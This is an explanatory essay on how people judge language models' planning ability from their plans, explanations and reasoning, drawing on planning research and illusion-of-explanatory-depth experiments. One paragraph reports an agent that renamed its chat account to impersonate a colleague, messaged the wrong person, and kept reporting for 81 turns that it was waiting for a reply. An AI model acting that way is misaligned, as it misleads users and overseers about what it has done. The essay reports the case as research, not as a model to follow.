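# How users judge language models' planning ability from their explanations

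## Plans, explanations and what a user has to judge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write plans. A user describes a goal, such as a week abroad or a new feature in a program, and the model replies with a list of steps. Many products also let the model carry out those steps, for example by calling a booking service or editing the code. Developers call a model set up this way an agent. Before handing over the job, the user often has little information except the model's text. Researchers in psychology, automated planning and human-computer interaction study how well people can judge from this text whether a plan would work and whether the model could carry it out.

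One of the tasks that He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave to their participants is a good example. The user wants to leave for Japan at 8 a.m. on 1 October and return at 11 p.m. on 7 October. The trip has to take in seven attractions, from Tokyo Disneyland to Mount Fuji, with the deer park in Nara fixed for 4 October, and no hotel may cost more than 10,000 yen a night. The assistant in the study wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a call to a simulated booking tool. Suppose a user receives such a plan, clearly worded and in a sensible order, and has to decide whether to let the assistant go ahead. That decision involves three questions:

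- Is this plan valid? That is, would these steps, taken in this order, produce the trip the user asked for?
- Does the model usually produce valid plans for trips like this one? How reliably a model does so for a given kind of problem is its planning ability.
- Can the model carry this plan out? How reliably a model, given a valid plan, completes the steps is its execution ability.

The answers to these questions can differ. A poor planner sometimes produces a valid plan, a good one sometimes makes mistakes, and either may book the wrong night when carrying out the plan. Which question matters most depends on the user's purpose. A user who will make the bookings personally needs only a valid plan, while a travel agency choosing a model for next year's customers cares far more about planning ability than about any single itinerary.

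Studies often merge the questions too. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted that executing the plan would give a correct outcome, and scored the answer against an expert rating of the plan alone. A participant who found the itinerary sound but doubted the assistant's ability to book it would have had to answer no, which the scoring would have counted as misplaced distrust of a good plan. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separated two of the questions by having participants accept or reject each plan and also rate their trust in the planner on a seven-point scale. Participants only read the plans on a screen, so the planner's ability to execute them was not a factor.

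### What makes a plan valid

Automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs for finding sequences of actions, has an exact definition of success. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) defines a planning problem as a starting state (the facts true at the start), a goal (the facts that must be true at the end) and a set of available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

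A sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ begins in state s₀. Each action aᵢ changes state sᵢ₋₁ into state sᵢ by removing the facts it makes false and adding the facts it makes true. The sequence succeeds if the preconditions of every aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁ and every goal fact holds in sₙ.

Valmeekam and colleagues reserve the word "plan" for sequences that pass this test. Users mostly see sequences that nobody has tested, so "plan" here means any sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting state to a goal. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal.

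Blocksworld, a standard test problem in the field, shows how a single step can invalidate a plan. A robot arm moves coloured blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. It can stack a block only on another block that has nothing on top. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow. A model proposes four steps: pick up the blue block, stack it on the yellow block, pick up the red block, stack it on the blue block. The plan is valid if all three blocks start separately on the table. If the yellow block starts on top of the red one, the plan fails at the third step because the arm can't pick up the red block.

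| Step | What it requires | What holds when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up blue | Blue is clear and on the table; the arm is empty | All of it |
| Stack blue on yellow | The arm holds blue; yellow is clear | All of it |
| Pick up red | Red is clear and on the table; the arm is empty | Red is not clear: yellow and blue sit on it |
| Stack red on blue | The arm holds red; blue is clear | The arm is empty |

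The text of the plan is identical in both cases. A reader who checks only that each step follows sensibly from the one before will accept it both times, because the third step conflicts with a fact about the starting position, not with an earlier step. The first two steps, half of the plan, were possible, but they left the goal unmet and put one more block on top of the red one. A valid plan for this starting position needs six steps, beginning with moving the yellow block to the table.

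A plan can fail even if every step is possible. In *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted failed plans into those that break a rule of the problem, those whose steps are all allowed but never reach the goal, and those that aim at the wrong goal. Across six kinds of puzzle, rule violations made up 47 of 48 failures for GPT-4, now an old model, and 23 of 31 for the newer o1-preview. Most of o1-preview's other failures were plans that followed the rules but never reached the goal. Wang, Li and colleagues also suggest that rule violations go undetected by readers, and even by the model, because a step can break a physical constraint and still sound logical in ordinary language.

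A program can check any Blocksworld plan against the domain's written rules, but nobody has a full list of preconditions for a week in Japan. The plan can't show, for example, whether the hotel has a room at that price on 3 October. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that in everyday domains like this, people tend to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt even when it could not work. A valid plan may also be a poor one, such as an itinerary that crosses the country three times. Planning researchers call a plan optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost.

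### From a valid plan to a finished job

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. They argue that critics have often mistaken failures of execution for failures of planning or reasoning, partly because people who know how to do a routine task can usually do it. Models may show a knowing-doing gap, a difference between how often they state the right procedure and how often they follow it.

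*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an odd failure of this kind. The task nearly spelled out the plan, which was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner over the company chat where a code repository was, copy the repository, and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A user who read the three-step plan beforehand would not have found this fault in it.

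Even a low error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any single error ruins the task, then the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. For twenty steps, that is about 36% when each step is 95% reliable and about 82% when each is 99% reliable. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to find the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of success drops below one half at 14 steps for a model that is 95% reliable per step, and at 69 steps for one that is 99% reliable. So a user who is correctly 95% sure of each step in a twenty-step plan is far too confident if they are also 95% sure of the whole plan.

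But real agents depart from the assumptions behind that arithmetic in both directions. One error can make later errors more likely. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier turns, its accuracy on later turns fell, although this did not happen with models that reason before answering. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They add that harder tasks may explain part of such differences.

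An agent that can notice and repair its errors, however, does better than pᵗ. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a small calculated model rather than data. At each step, a run that is going well has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run carrying an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repair, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance at each step of repairing an error it carries, the figure rises to about 60%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It reports that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and that there is no reliable way yet to predict which. The 36% is therefore better read as a warning about long plans in general than as a forecast for any particular agent.

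### Four kinds of text

The text from which a user judges all this may be any of four things, and they bear on different questions.

- A plan description sets out the steps the model proposes, for example a morning train from Kyoto to Nara on 4 October and then the deer park. This is the text to check for validity.
- A post-hoc explanation is a justification the model writes after giving its answer or plan, such as its reasons for putting Kyoto before Osaka.
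- A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a reasoning model writes before its answer. It might compare two routes and drop one. Readers easily take it for a record of how the plan came about, which it is only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output.
- A self-forecast is the model's stated probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task: "I am 90% confident that I can book all of this within budget."

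Researchers use the word "explanation" loosely. Chen and colleagues showed participants explanations they had produced by hand, which stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, named the action that broke a rule or the ball that never reached its room. These explanations are closer to an examiner's report than to what a model would normally say about its own plan, so even if they help people, a model's own justifications may not.

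Clarity also depends on who is reading. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note that the simplest explanation of a decision could be a trace of the reasoning behind it, but that understanding the trace depends on what the reader already knows and believes. In their example, a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to colleagues. A system that adapts its wording well to a traveller who has never been to Japan will therefore seem clear to that traveller even if the itinerary is poor.

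### When a clear explanation is evidence of ability

It is tempting to conclude that clear explanations tell a user nothing, but that goes too far. A clear explanation is evidence of ability to the extent that able agents produce one more often than unable agents do. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the revision:

P(able | clear) = P(clear | able) × P(able) / [P(clear | able) × P(able) + P(clear | unable) × P(unable)]

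In an example with invented numbers, 60 of 100 agents can plan trips reliably, and 54 of those 60 (90%) explain their plans clearly. If only 20% of the 40 unreliable agents explain clearly, they add 8 more, so 54 of the 62 clear explainers are reliable. A clear explanation then raises the probability that an agent is reliable from 60% to 87%. If 85% of the unreliable agents explain clearly, they add 34, and the probability rises only to 61% (54 of 88), even though the explanations may be just as good to read.

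The strength of a clear explanation as evidence of planning ability depends on how often agents that cannot plan also explain clearly, and a user who sees one good explanation cannot observe that rate. Experience with people may suggest that it is low, since someone who has never organised a trip usually struggles to talk through one in detail. (People also misjudge their own understanding. In the illusion of explanatory depth, they tend to think they understand how something works better than they do, until they try to explain it.) There is less reason to assume a low rate for language models. Valmeekam and colleagues observe that developers first built them to continue sequences of words, with no guarantee about the result beyond its coherence. Such training directly rewards something close to fluent, orderly prose, so one would expect models that plan poorly to produce it too.

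The same reasoning suggests that a user should look for something in the text that an agent without the ability would find hard to produce. In the block example, the model could list which block sits on which after each step. A model that has lost track of the yellow block will probably get that list wrong, and the user can check it. A correct list is better evidence than a confident tone, but it is evidence only about planning. A model that tracks the blocks perfectly in writing may still fail when it has to move them.

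### Measuring how well people judge

A user who believes that 20% of unable agents explain clearly, when the true figure is 85%, will be 87% confident that an agent with a clear explanation is able, although only 61% confidence is warranted. If the user then hands over jobs that a 61% chance would not justify, the result is overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews decades of work on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. One of its cases is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine, since an operator under pressure may leave a trusted machine switched off. They use "overtrust"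 for the attitude, meaning trust that exceeds what the system can do. This distinction between trust and reliance is useful when reading experiments, because some record ratings of trust and others record what people did.

Two measures describe how good someone's confidence is. The calibration gap is average stated confidence minus the actual rate of success. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers often report discrimination as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

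Suppose a rater looks at ten plans, five of them valid, and gives each an 80% chance of being valid. Average confidence is 80% and the success rate is 50%, so the rater is overconfident by 30 points. All 25 pairs of a valid and an invalid plan are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose another rater gives 90% to each valid plan and 70% to each invalid one. This rater is also overconfident by 30 points on average, but the AUROC is 1. The ratings are too high but still useful, because accepting only the plans rated 90% would select every valid plan and no invalid ones. A rater who gives 50% to all ten plans has no calibration gap but doesn't help a user choose between them.

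In many experiments, participants answer only yes or no, which leaves out part of what a user has to judge. The calibrated trust score used by He and colleagues counts a participant as right for trusting a top-rated plan or distrusting a lower-rated one. Of the six plans their assistant wrote, three were correct and three had flaws. A participant who saw the unedited plans and trusted all of them would match the experts on three, and so would a participant who trusted none. But only the first would have handed over a job that was going to fail.

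## Psychology experiments on overconfidence in explanations

A user who takes a clear explanation as a sign of ability assumes that agents without the ability can't explain clearly. Psychologists have tested something close to this assumption in people. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had participants rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, write down how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, and Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

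This gives the assumption some support, since trying to explain exposed gaps, at least to the person explaining, who hadn't noticed them before. It is unclear how much of this applies to a chatbot's plan, because a plan is a procedure, and participants in these experiments judged their knowledge of procedures fairly well. They were also judging themselves, whereas a user has to judge a model.

### How the experiments work

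Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, summarise the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work. For four of these items, they wrote an explanation in causally connected steps. They were then asked a question that they could answer correctly only if they knew the mechanism, and finally received an expert's explanation of it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated this sequence with one extra task and specified when participants gave each rating.

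| Stage | What the participant does | What the participant then rates |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Studies examples of different depths of understanding | Nothing yet |
| First rating | Reads the list of items | Understanding of every item |
| Explanation | Writes a causal account of a few items | Understanding of those items |
| Diagnostic question | Answers a question about the mechanism | Understanding of those items again |
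| Expert account | Reads a short expert description | First the understanding they had before reading it, then the understanding they have now |

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's diagnostic question about a hand-operated air pump was how pulling the handle causes air to enter the chamber. They treated the rating after this question as the best estimate of what a participant knew, and measured the illusion as the difference between that rating and the first one. Participants gave two separate ratings at the end because a good expert account teaches people something, so a single rating would mix what they had just learned with what they had known before.

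Gaviria and Corredor report that Johnson and colleagues calculated an effect size of 0.49 from Rozenblit and Keil's second and third studies, meaning that the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation after people tried to explain. If the ratings before and after explaining followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen "before" rating would be higher than a randomly chosen "after" rating about 64% of the time. The effect is moderate, and an experiment needs about 64 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it.

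The fall in a participant's rating, such as from 6 to 4 for their understanding of zippers, shows how much they changed their mind. It is not a calibration gap, because both ratings are the participant's own opinion. To measure how far either rating was from the truth, somebody has to score the explanation.

Gaviria and Corredor describe one traditional account of the illusion, in which people have a rough theory of what kind of thing they are dealing with and mistake it for knowledge of the details. For example, somebody who can name the natural disasters associated with climate change may assume that they also know how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light. But this account doesn't explain why the illusion is larger for some topics than for others. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which university graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from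 their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Experienced programmers may therefore also be prone to the illusion when they read a plan for changing a program.

### Why people judge procedures better

Rozenblit and Keil repeated the test with other kinds of knowledge. Participants rated how well they knew facts such as the capitals of countries, narratives such as the plots of films, and procedures such as how to cook pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that the illusion was much smaller for facts and narratives, and absent for procedures. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, a study of children from kindergarten to fourth grade, also describe adults as much more accurate about these other kinds of knowledge than about explanations. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the illusion to properties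 that are distinctive to explanatory understanding.

*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), a University of Waterloo thesis, reports six preregistered experiments, meaning that the researcher publicly fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Contrary to earlier findings, participants showed the illusion for the plots of films they knew, but they again showed none for common procedures.

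Since a plan is a procedure, this exception looks reassuring for people who read plans, but whether it should reassure them depends on why the exception exists. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) reports that Rozenblit and Keil attributed it to procedures being routine and more accessible in memory. Someone who wonders whether they know how to cook pasta can recall the last time they did it. If they can't remember what comes after boiling the water, they discover the gap before they rate their understanding. Remembering how they used a zipper wouldn't give them this check, because people can close a zipper every day without learning what the slider does to the teeth.

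If this explanation is right, people avoid overconfidence about a procedure because they have done it before, not because it is a sequence of steps. A user who has never been to Japan can compare the booking assistant's itinerary only with trips to other places. Booking a hotel and catching a train are familiar, so each line of the plan reads like something the user has done many times. But the plan depends on particulars the user has no memory of, such as the travel time between attractions. The experiments on procedures can't settle whether people would judge such a plan well, because they used common procedures and so couldn't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of procedural form.

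Zemla and Corral describe a study in which some participants watched a video of a pilot landing a plane, a procedure hardly anyone has tried. The video contained almost no useful information, and a professional pilot called it "100% useless". Yet participants who had watched it were more confident that they could land a plane safely than participants who had not. Kardas and O'Brien (2018) make a more general claim in their title, *Easier Seen Than Done: Merely Watching Others Perform Can Foster an Illusion of Skill Acquisition*. The landing study shows that confidence about an untried procedure can rise with almost no gain in knowledge. It doesn't demonstrate an illusion of explanatory depth, because participants didn't have to explain anything and rated their ability, not their understanding.

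Research on political policies may be a closer match. A policy, like a plan, is a set of actions meant to produce some result, and most people who judge one have never carried it out. In an experiment by Fernbach and colleagues that Zemla and Corral summarise, participants rated how well they understood certain policies. Some then listed reasons for a policy, while others explained how it works. Explaining lowered the ratings significantly but listing reasons did not, so people had apparently overestimated their understanding.

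This also suggests that "knowing a plan" can mean either knowing the order of its steps or knowing what each step requires and changes. People are good at judging whether they have the first kind of knowledge about cooking pasta. Checking whether a plan is valid takes the second kind, which is much closer to the causal chain that Rozenblit and Keil asked for than to a recipe. A reader could recite the four block moves from the earlier example without a mistake and still not notice that the yellow block is sitting on the red one. So although a plan looks like a procedure, judging it may be more like judging one's understanding of a device.

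### Do people misjudge, or misread the question?

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that much of the illusion came from the wording of the first question. Rozenblit and Keil had asked participants how well they felt they understood each item. A participant might reasonably think this meant knowing what a zipper is for and how to use it, and give a high rating. Writing the explanation then shows the participant that the question was about the parts and how they move. The second rating would be lower because the participant is answering a different question.

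Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested whether more specific instructions reduce the illusion of explanatory depth. They gave 83 students a list of 15 objects. One group received the original instructions, while the other had to rate specifically how deeply they understood the objects' physical and mechanical workings. All the students then explained a zipper and a hand pump. Ratings fell less in the group with the more specific instructions, with an effect size of 0.60 for the two objects together. They report that the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. Their combined analysis treats each student's results for the two objects as if they came from two different people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. But the instructions also had a significant effect on each object separately, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the combined analysis.

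Other experiments found similar results. Zemla and Corral cite Alter and colleagues, who found a smaller illusion when they asked people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen's parts enable it to work, rather than how a pen works. Zemla and Corral varied only the pictures. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Half saw the devices whole, and half saw them with their parts exposed, such as a car with the hood up or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and exposing the parts lowered ratings for every device except the spray bottle. In a second experiment, without pictures, participants gave lower ratings after true-or-false questions about mechanisms than after questions about functions, even though they never learned whether their answers were right.

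I think this evidence shows that confusion between function and mechanism contributes to the illusion but doesn't fully explain it. As Zemla and Corral point out, participants in the classic experiment read a detailed account of the mechanism of a ballpoint pen before they rated anything. They had therefore seen what kind of understanding the scale measured. If they still rated how well they could use a device, they were making a mistake about their own knowledge that the experimenter's wording doesn't fully explain.

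Results for natural phenomena also count against the objection. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion for tides and earthquakes, which have no function that a participant could confuse with their mechanism. The illusion seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that confusing function with mechanism was a small factor. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's results suggest that it is a larger one, at least for zippers and pumps.

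Another experiment by Alter and colleagues is harder to interpret. Before the main task, participants explained either why or how they do everyday things such as getting dressed or backing up a computer. The illusion was smaller after the "how" questions. If these questions worked by making people think about mechanisms from the start, they should have lowered the first ratings, but Zemla and Corral report that those ratings were unaffected. The difference must have arisen later, when participants explained the devices and rated themselves again. Zemla and Corral suggest that people who describe how to drive a car are describing a procedure, and may not think about how the engine works.

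It may not matter much to someone reading a plan which side is right, because nobody gives them a carefully worded scale. Zemla and Corral suggest that people sometimes replace a hard question, "do I know how the parts produce the result?", with an easier one, "do I know how to use it?" A user could similarly check whether an itinerary includes all seven attractions instead of the harder question of whether every step is possible when its turn comes. An itinerary can include all seven and still fail on the second day.

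If the result of the experiment with exposed parts carries over to plans, an itinerary that lists what each step depends on (a room at the right price, a train that runs on that date) should make readers less confident than the same itinerary without the list. Presenting plans this way would be useful if readers were overconfident to begin with. However, plans differ from objects like staplers, and neither Zemla and Corral nor Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested plans.

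### Lower confidence is not always better judgment

The usual interpretation of the fall in ratings is that explaining something shows people what they don't know about it. The Waterloo thesis complicates this interpretation because its participants also lowered their ratings for things they had not tried to explain. After explaining how a helicopter or a zipper works, they rated their understanding of speedometers lower, even though explaining a zipper could not have shown them a gap in their knowledge of speedometers.

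The thesis proposes that failing to explain an item makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of it and also makes them feel, for a while, less knowledgeable about most other things. There is some evidence for both effects. The researcher used ChatGPT to score the explanations for quality and compared the scores with how well participants had thought they understood each item. The more participants had overestimated their understanding, the more they lowered their ratings, but this relationship held only for items they had explained. Ratings for the other items also fell, which seems to reflect a general loss of confidence.

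The two effects have different consequences for someone choosing between plans. Suppose a user rates two plans at 6 out of 7, though only one is valid, and then tries to explain how each would work. If both ratings drop to 4, the user is less overconfident but no better able to tell which plan to accept. If the invalid plan's rating drops to 3 and the other stays at 6, the user is better able to choose between them. A general loss of confidence can therefore close a calibration gap without improving discrimination. A study that reports only average confidence before and after an explanation can't distinguish the two cases.

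The illusion also depends on what else is on the list. In the last experiment of the thesis, the researcher added common procedures to a design that had produced the illusion in two earlier experiments, and the illusion disappeared completely. One possible reason is that including things people really can do changes their sense of what a high rating means. Self-ratings are partly comparisons, so half a standard deviation is not a fixed amount by which people overrate themselves.

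Warning people that they will be tested seems to reduce their overconfidence somewhat. The blog Skeptophilia quotes Rozenblit and Keil's finding that participants' ratings fell less when they were told about the later test, although the fall was still significant. Reflective people may also be less prone to the illusion. Psychologists often measure reflectiveness with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one version, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people want to say that the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25. Gaviria and Corredor cite Fernbach and colleagues, who found that people who scored higher on the test overestimated their understanding of commercial products less.

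Gaviria and Corredor tested whether careful thinking causes the difference. In their experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, and some had to hold patterns and syllables in memory while doing so. This extra burden had no direct effect on the illusion, though it should have made it larger if the illusion comes from quick, intuitive judgment. They found only in later, exploratory analyses that students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion and that more analytical students showed a smaller one. They also failed to reproduce their earlier result that people overestimate themselves more on topics they feel they ought to know about. I would not conclude from this that telling users to think harder will fix the problem.

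### Reading an explanation by somebody else

The participants so far mostly explained things themselves, whereas a chatbot user mostly reads. Zemla and Corral review several findings which suggest that text and images can make people feel they understand more without teaching them more. Ikeda and colleagues found that people thought they understood neuroscience findings better when the findings came with images of brain activity than with a bar graph of the same information. In work by Rhodes and colleagues, participants read a flawed scientific report, and those who scored low on cognitive reflection reported a better understanding of the mechanism than those who scored high. This is closer to the situation of a user reading an invalid plan, because the text itself was faulty.

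People also seem to count other people's knowledge as partly their own. According to Zemla and Corral, people believe they understand a phenomenon better when they hear that scientists understand it, and when they have access to information, such as through the internet. A chatbot also gives its users access to a great deal of information, so it might have a similar effect. The danger is that a traveller who feels they now understand how trips around Japan work will also feel qualified to check the chatbot's itinerary, and be less likely to ask someone who has been there.

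But feeling that one understands a plan is different from believing that its author can plan. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists the illusion of explanatory depth separately from a second illusion, in which someone who receives an explanation wrongly believes that the explainer understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete. The second illusion matters most when a user reads a model's plan, but the paper is an essay about how scientists work and includes no experiment that measures the illusion's size. The effect size of 0.49 comes from people rating their own understanding, so it should not be used to estimate how much users overrate models.

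Someone who correctly believes that an explainer understands a task still does not know whether the explainer can do it. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure does not test whether participants can repair a zipper. Most people can ride a bicycle, but Zemla and Corral cite a study by Lawson in which most participants, including many experts, could not accurately draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s calculated correctly which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. His explanation was wrong, however, and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different problems.

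In these cases people can do something that they can't explain. A user of a language model has to worry about the opposite case, where the explanation is good but the ability is missing. The experiments provide less evidence about that case, but they give a reason to expect it to be less common in people when the explanation has to be detailed. People who don't know how a device works tend to realize it when they have to write down each step, and their explanations tend to be poor. Listeners also get a warning when the speaker hesitates or skips steps in the middle.

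A language model's explanation may not reveal that its plan would fail, since the explanation can be complete and orderly either way. How strongly a clear explanation indicates planning ability therefore depends on how often models that can't do the task also produce one, which experiments on people can't measure.

The user also misses the part of the experiment that reduced participants' overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to write their own explanation and answer a question about it before they saw the expert's account, whereas a chatbot user starts with something that looks like the expert's account. Asking the model to explain its plan again doesn't fix this, because participants became less confident by explaining things themselves. To get the same benefit, the user would have to put the plan aside and write down how each step makes the next one possible, e.g. why the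 group will be in Nara on 4 October and where it will sleep the night before. That takes time, which the user was hoping to save, and it may only make them less sure of good and bad plans alike. But if they get stuck on a step, they at least know which one to check.

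## Tests of whether a model can carry out what it explains

Researchers have a model state the right procedure for a task and then check whether the model follows it. This tests whether language models, like people, struggle to explain tasks they can't do.

Planning researchers raised this question first, by checking whether models' plans worked. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues gave models problems such as block-stacking and tested every step of the answers. GPT-4 did best, but only about 12% of its plans were valid on average across the test domains. Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author, has argued that people overrate models because they mistake general planning knowledge for a plan someone could execute. For a week in Japan, general knowledge includes advice such as booking early and grouping attractions by city, which a model can pick up from guidebooks. An executable plan also has to make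 the steps fit together. For example, the group may need a hotel within reach of Nara on the night of 3 October that costs less than 10,000 yen. A reader who sees plenty of good advice may assume that the model has also checked that the steps fit together.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments in which o1, an early reasoning model, did much better than its predecessors on puzzles and decision tasks. The 12% is therefore out of date as a measure of what models can do. But Kambhampati's argument is about what readers infer from a plan, and readers can make the same mistake with a better planner. To test that inference, a study has to score both a model's explanation and its actions.

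### Defining a concept and then using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When they had it write text in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, but it correctly said they didn't when asked about the result. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

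Mancoridis and colleagues explain why exams work for people. A person who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the definition exposes the mistake. They formalize this by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if their interpretation is f*. A model might hold an interpretation that no person would, one that matches f* on every keystone question but differs elsewhere. If so, passing the exam doesn't show that the model understands the concept.

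To see how often this happens, they had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models then had to use each concept by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1. Guessing gets half of these questions wrong, so the models got about 27% wrong.

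Nearly every definition was correct, so a correct one could provide little information about a model. Models succeeded at production 60% of the time after a correct definition. With all the answers pooled, the overall success rate would have been 0.60 × 0.942, or about 56.5%, even if models had always failed after an incorrect definition. Learning that a definition was correct therefore raises the estimated chance of success by at most 3.5 percentage points. The same happens in the earlier example with invented numbers, where most of the agents that couldn't plan also explained clearly.

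However, the study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that definitions are worse evidence for models than for people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. That is easy to believe about rhymes but less obvious for psychological biases, where the models classified online forum posts and behavioural scientists supplied the correct labels. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might also disagree with an expert about whether a post is an example of it.

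### Working out the right action and then taking another

Defining a rhyme scheme and using it were separate requests, so the model might have failed to connect them. In a stricter test, the model works out the right action and takes it in the same answer. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which the model has several buttons and 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which the model doesn't know. If the model keeps pressing the button that has done best so far, it may never discover a better one.

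UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard rule for this kind of choice. A common version gives each button the score

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. Suppose that after 20 presses the red button has paid 0.5 on average over 10 presses and the blue one 0.3 over 2 presses. Red scores about 1.27 and blue about 2.03, so the rule picks blue even though it has paid less so far. A button that nobody has pressed yet comes before both, because its bonus is unlimited.

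Schmied and colleagues ran the test on Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, in 64 versions of the game:

1. The model writes out the UCB algorithm.
2. It calculates the score of each button from the record of earlier presses.
3. It chooses a button, and the game carries out the choice.

The reasoning counted as correct if the button with the highest score in the model's calculation also had the highest true score. The choice counted as optimal if the model pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

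The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but the model made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. Schmied and colleagues describe the 58% and 21% as shares of the cases with correct reasoning, but their introduction gives 64% for the greedy choice, and those two figures may be shares of all cases. On either reading, the model usually identified the right button but pressed a different one.

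Under these definitions, the greedy choice can differ from the optimal one only when the model has never pressed the highest-scoring button, so the test mostly measured reluctance to try something new. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB itself. The result is no reason to expect a booking assistant to ignore its own reasoning four times out of five. It does show that a correct calculation in the text doesn't guarantee the matching action, and that a user can catch this kind of failure only by comparing what the model wrote with what it did.

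Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, compared an ordinary model with a reasoning model and found a gap between explaining and doing in a different kind of problem. The questions use Hotelling's model of competition, in which two shops choose locations and prices, and each customer goes wherever the price plus the trouble of getting there is lowest. In three of the eight questions, a model had to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from prices and sales. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied it correctly, so "doing" here means only completing an analysis on paper.

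GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in roughly 30% of its answers and applied it correctly in 1 of 135. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini, the reasoning model, identified the principle in 37.0% of answers and applied it correctly in 18.5%. Singh also instructed the models to state their principles, derive predictions and only then decide. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini's two rates were both 25.9%, and Singh concludes that the instructions closed the gap completely.

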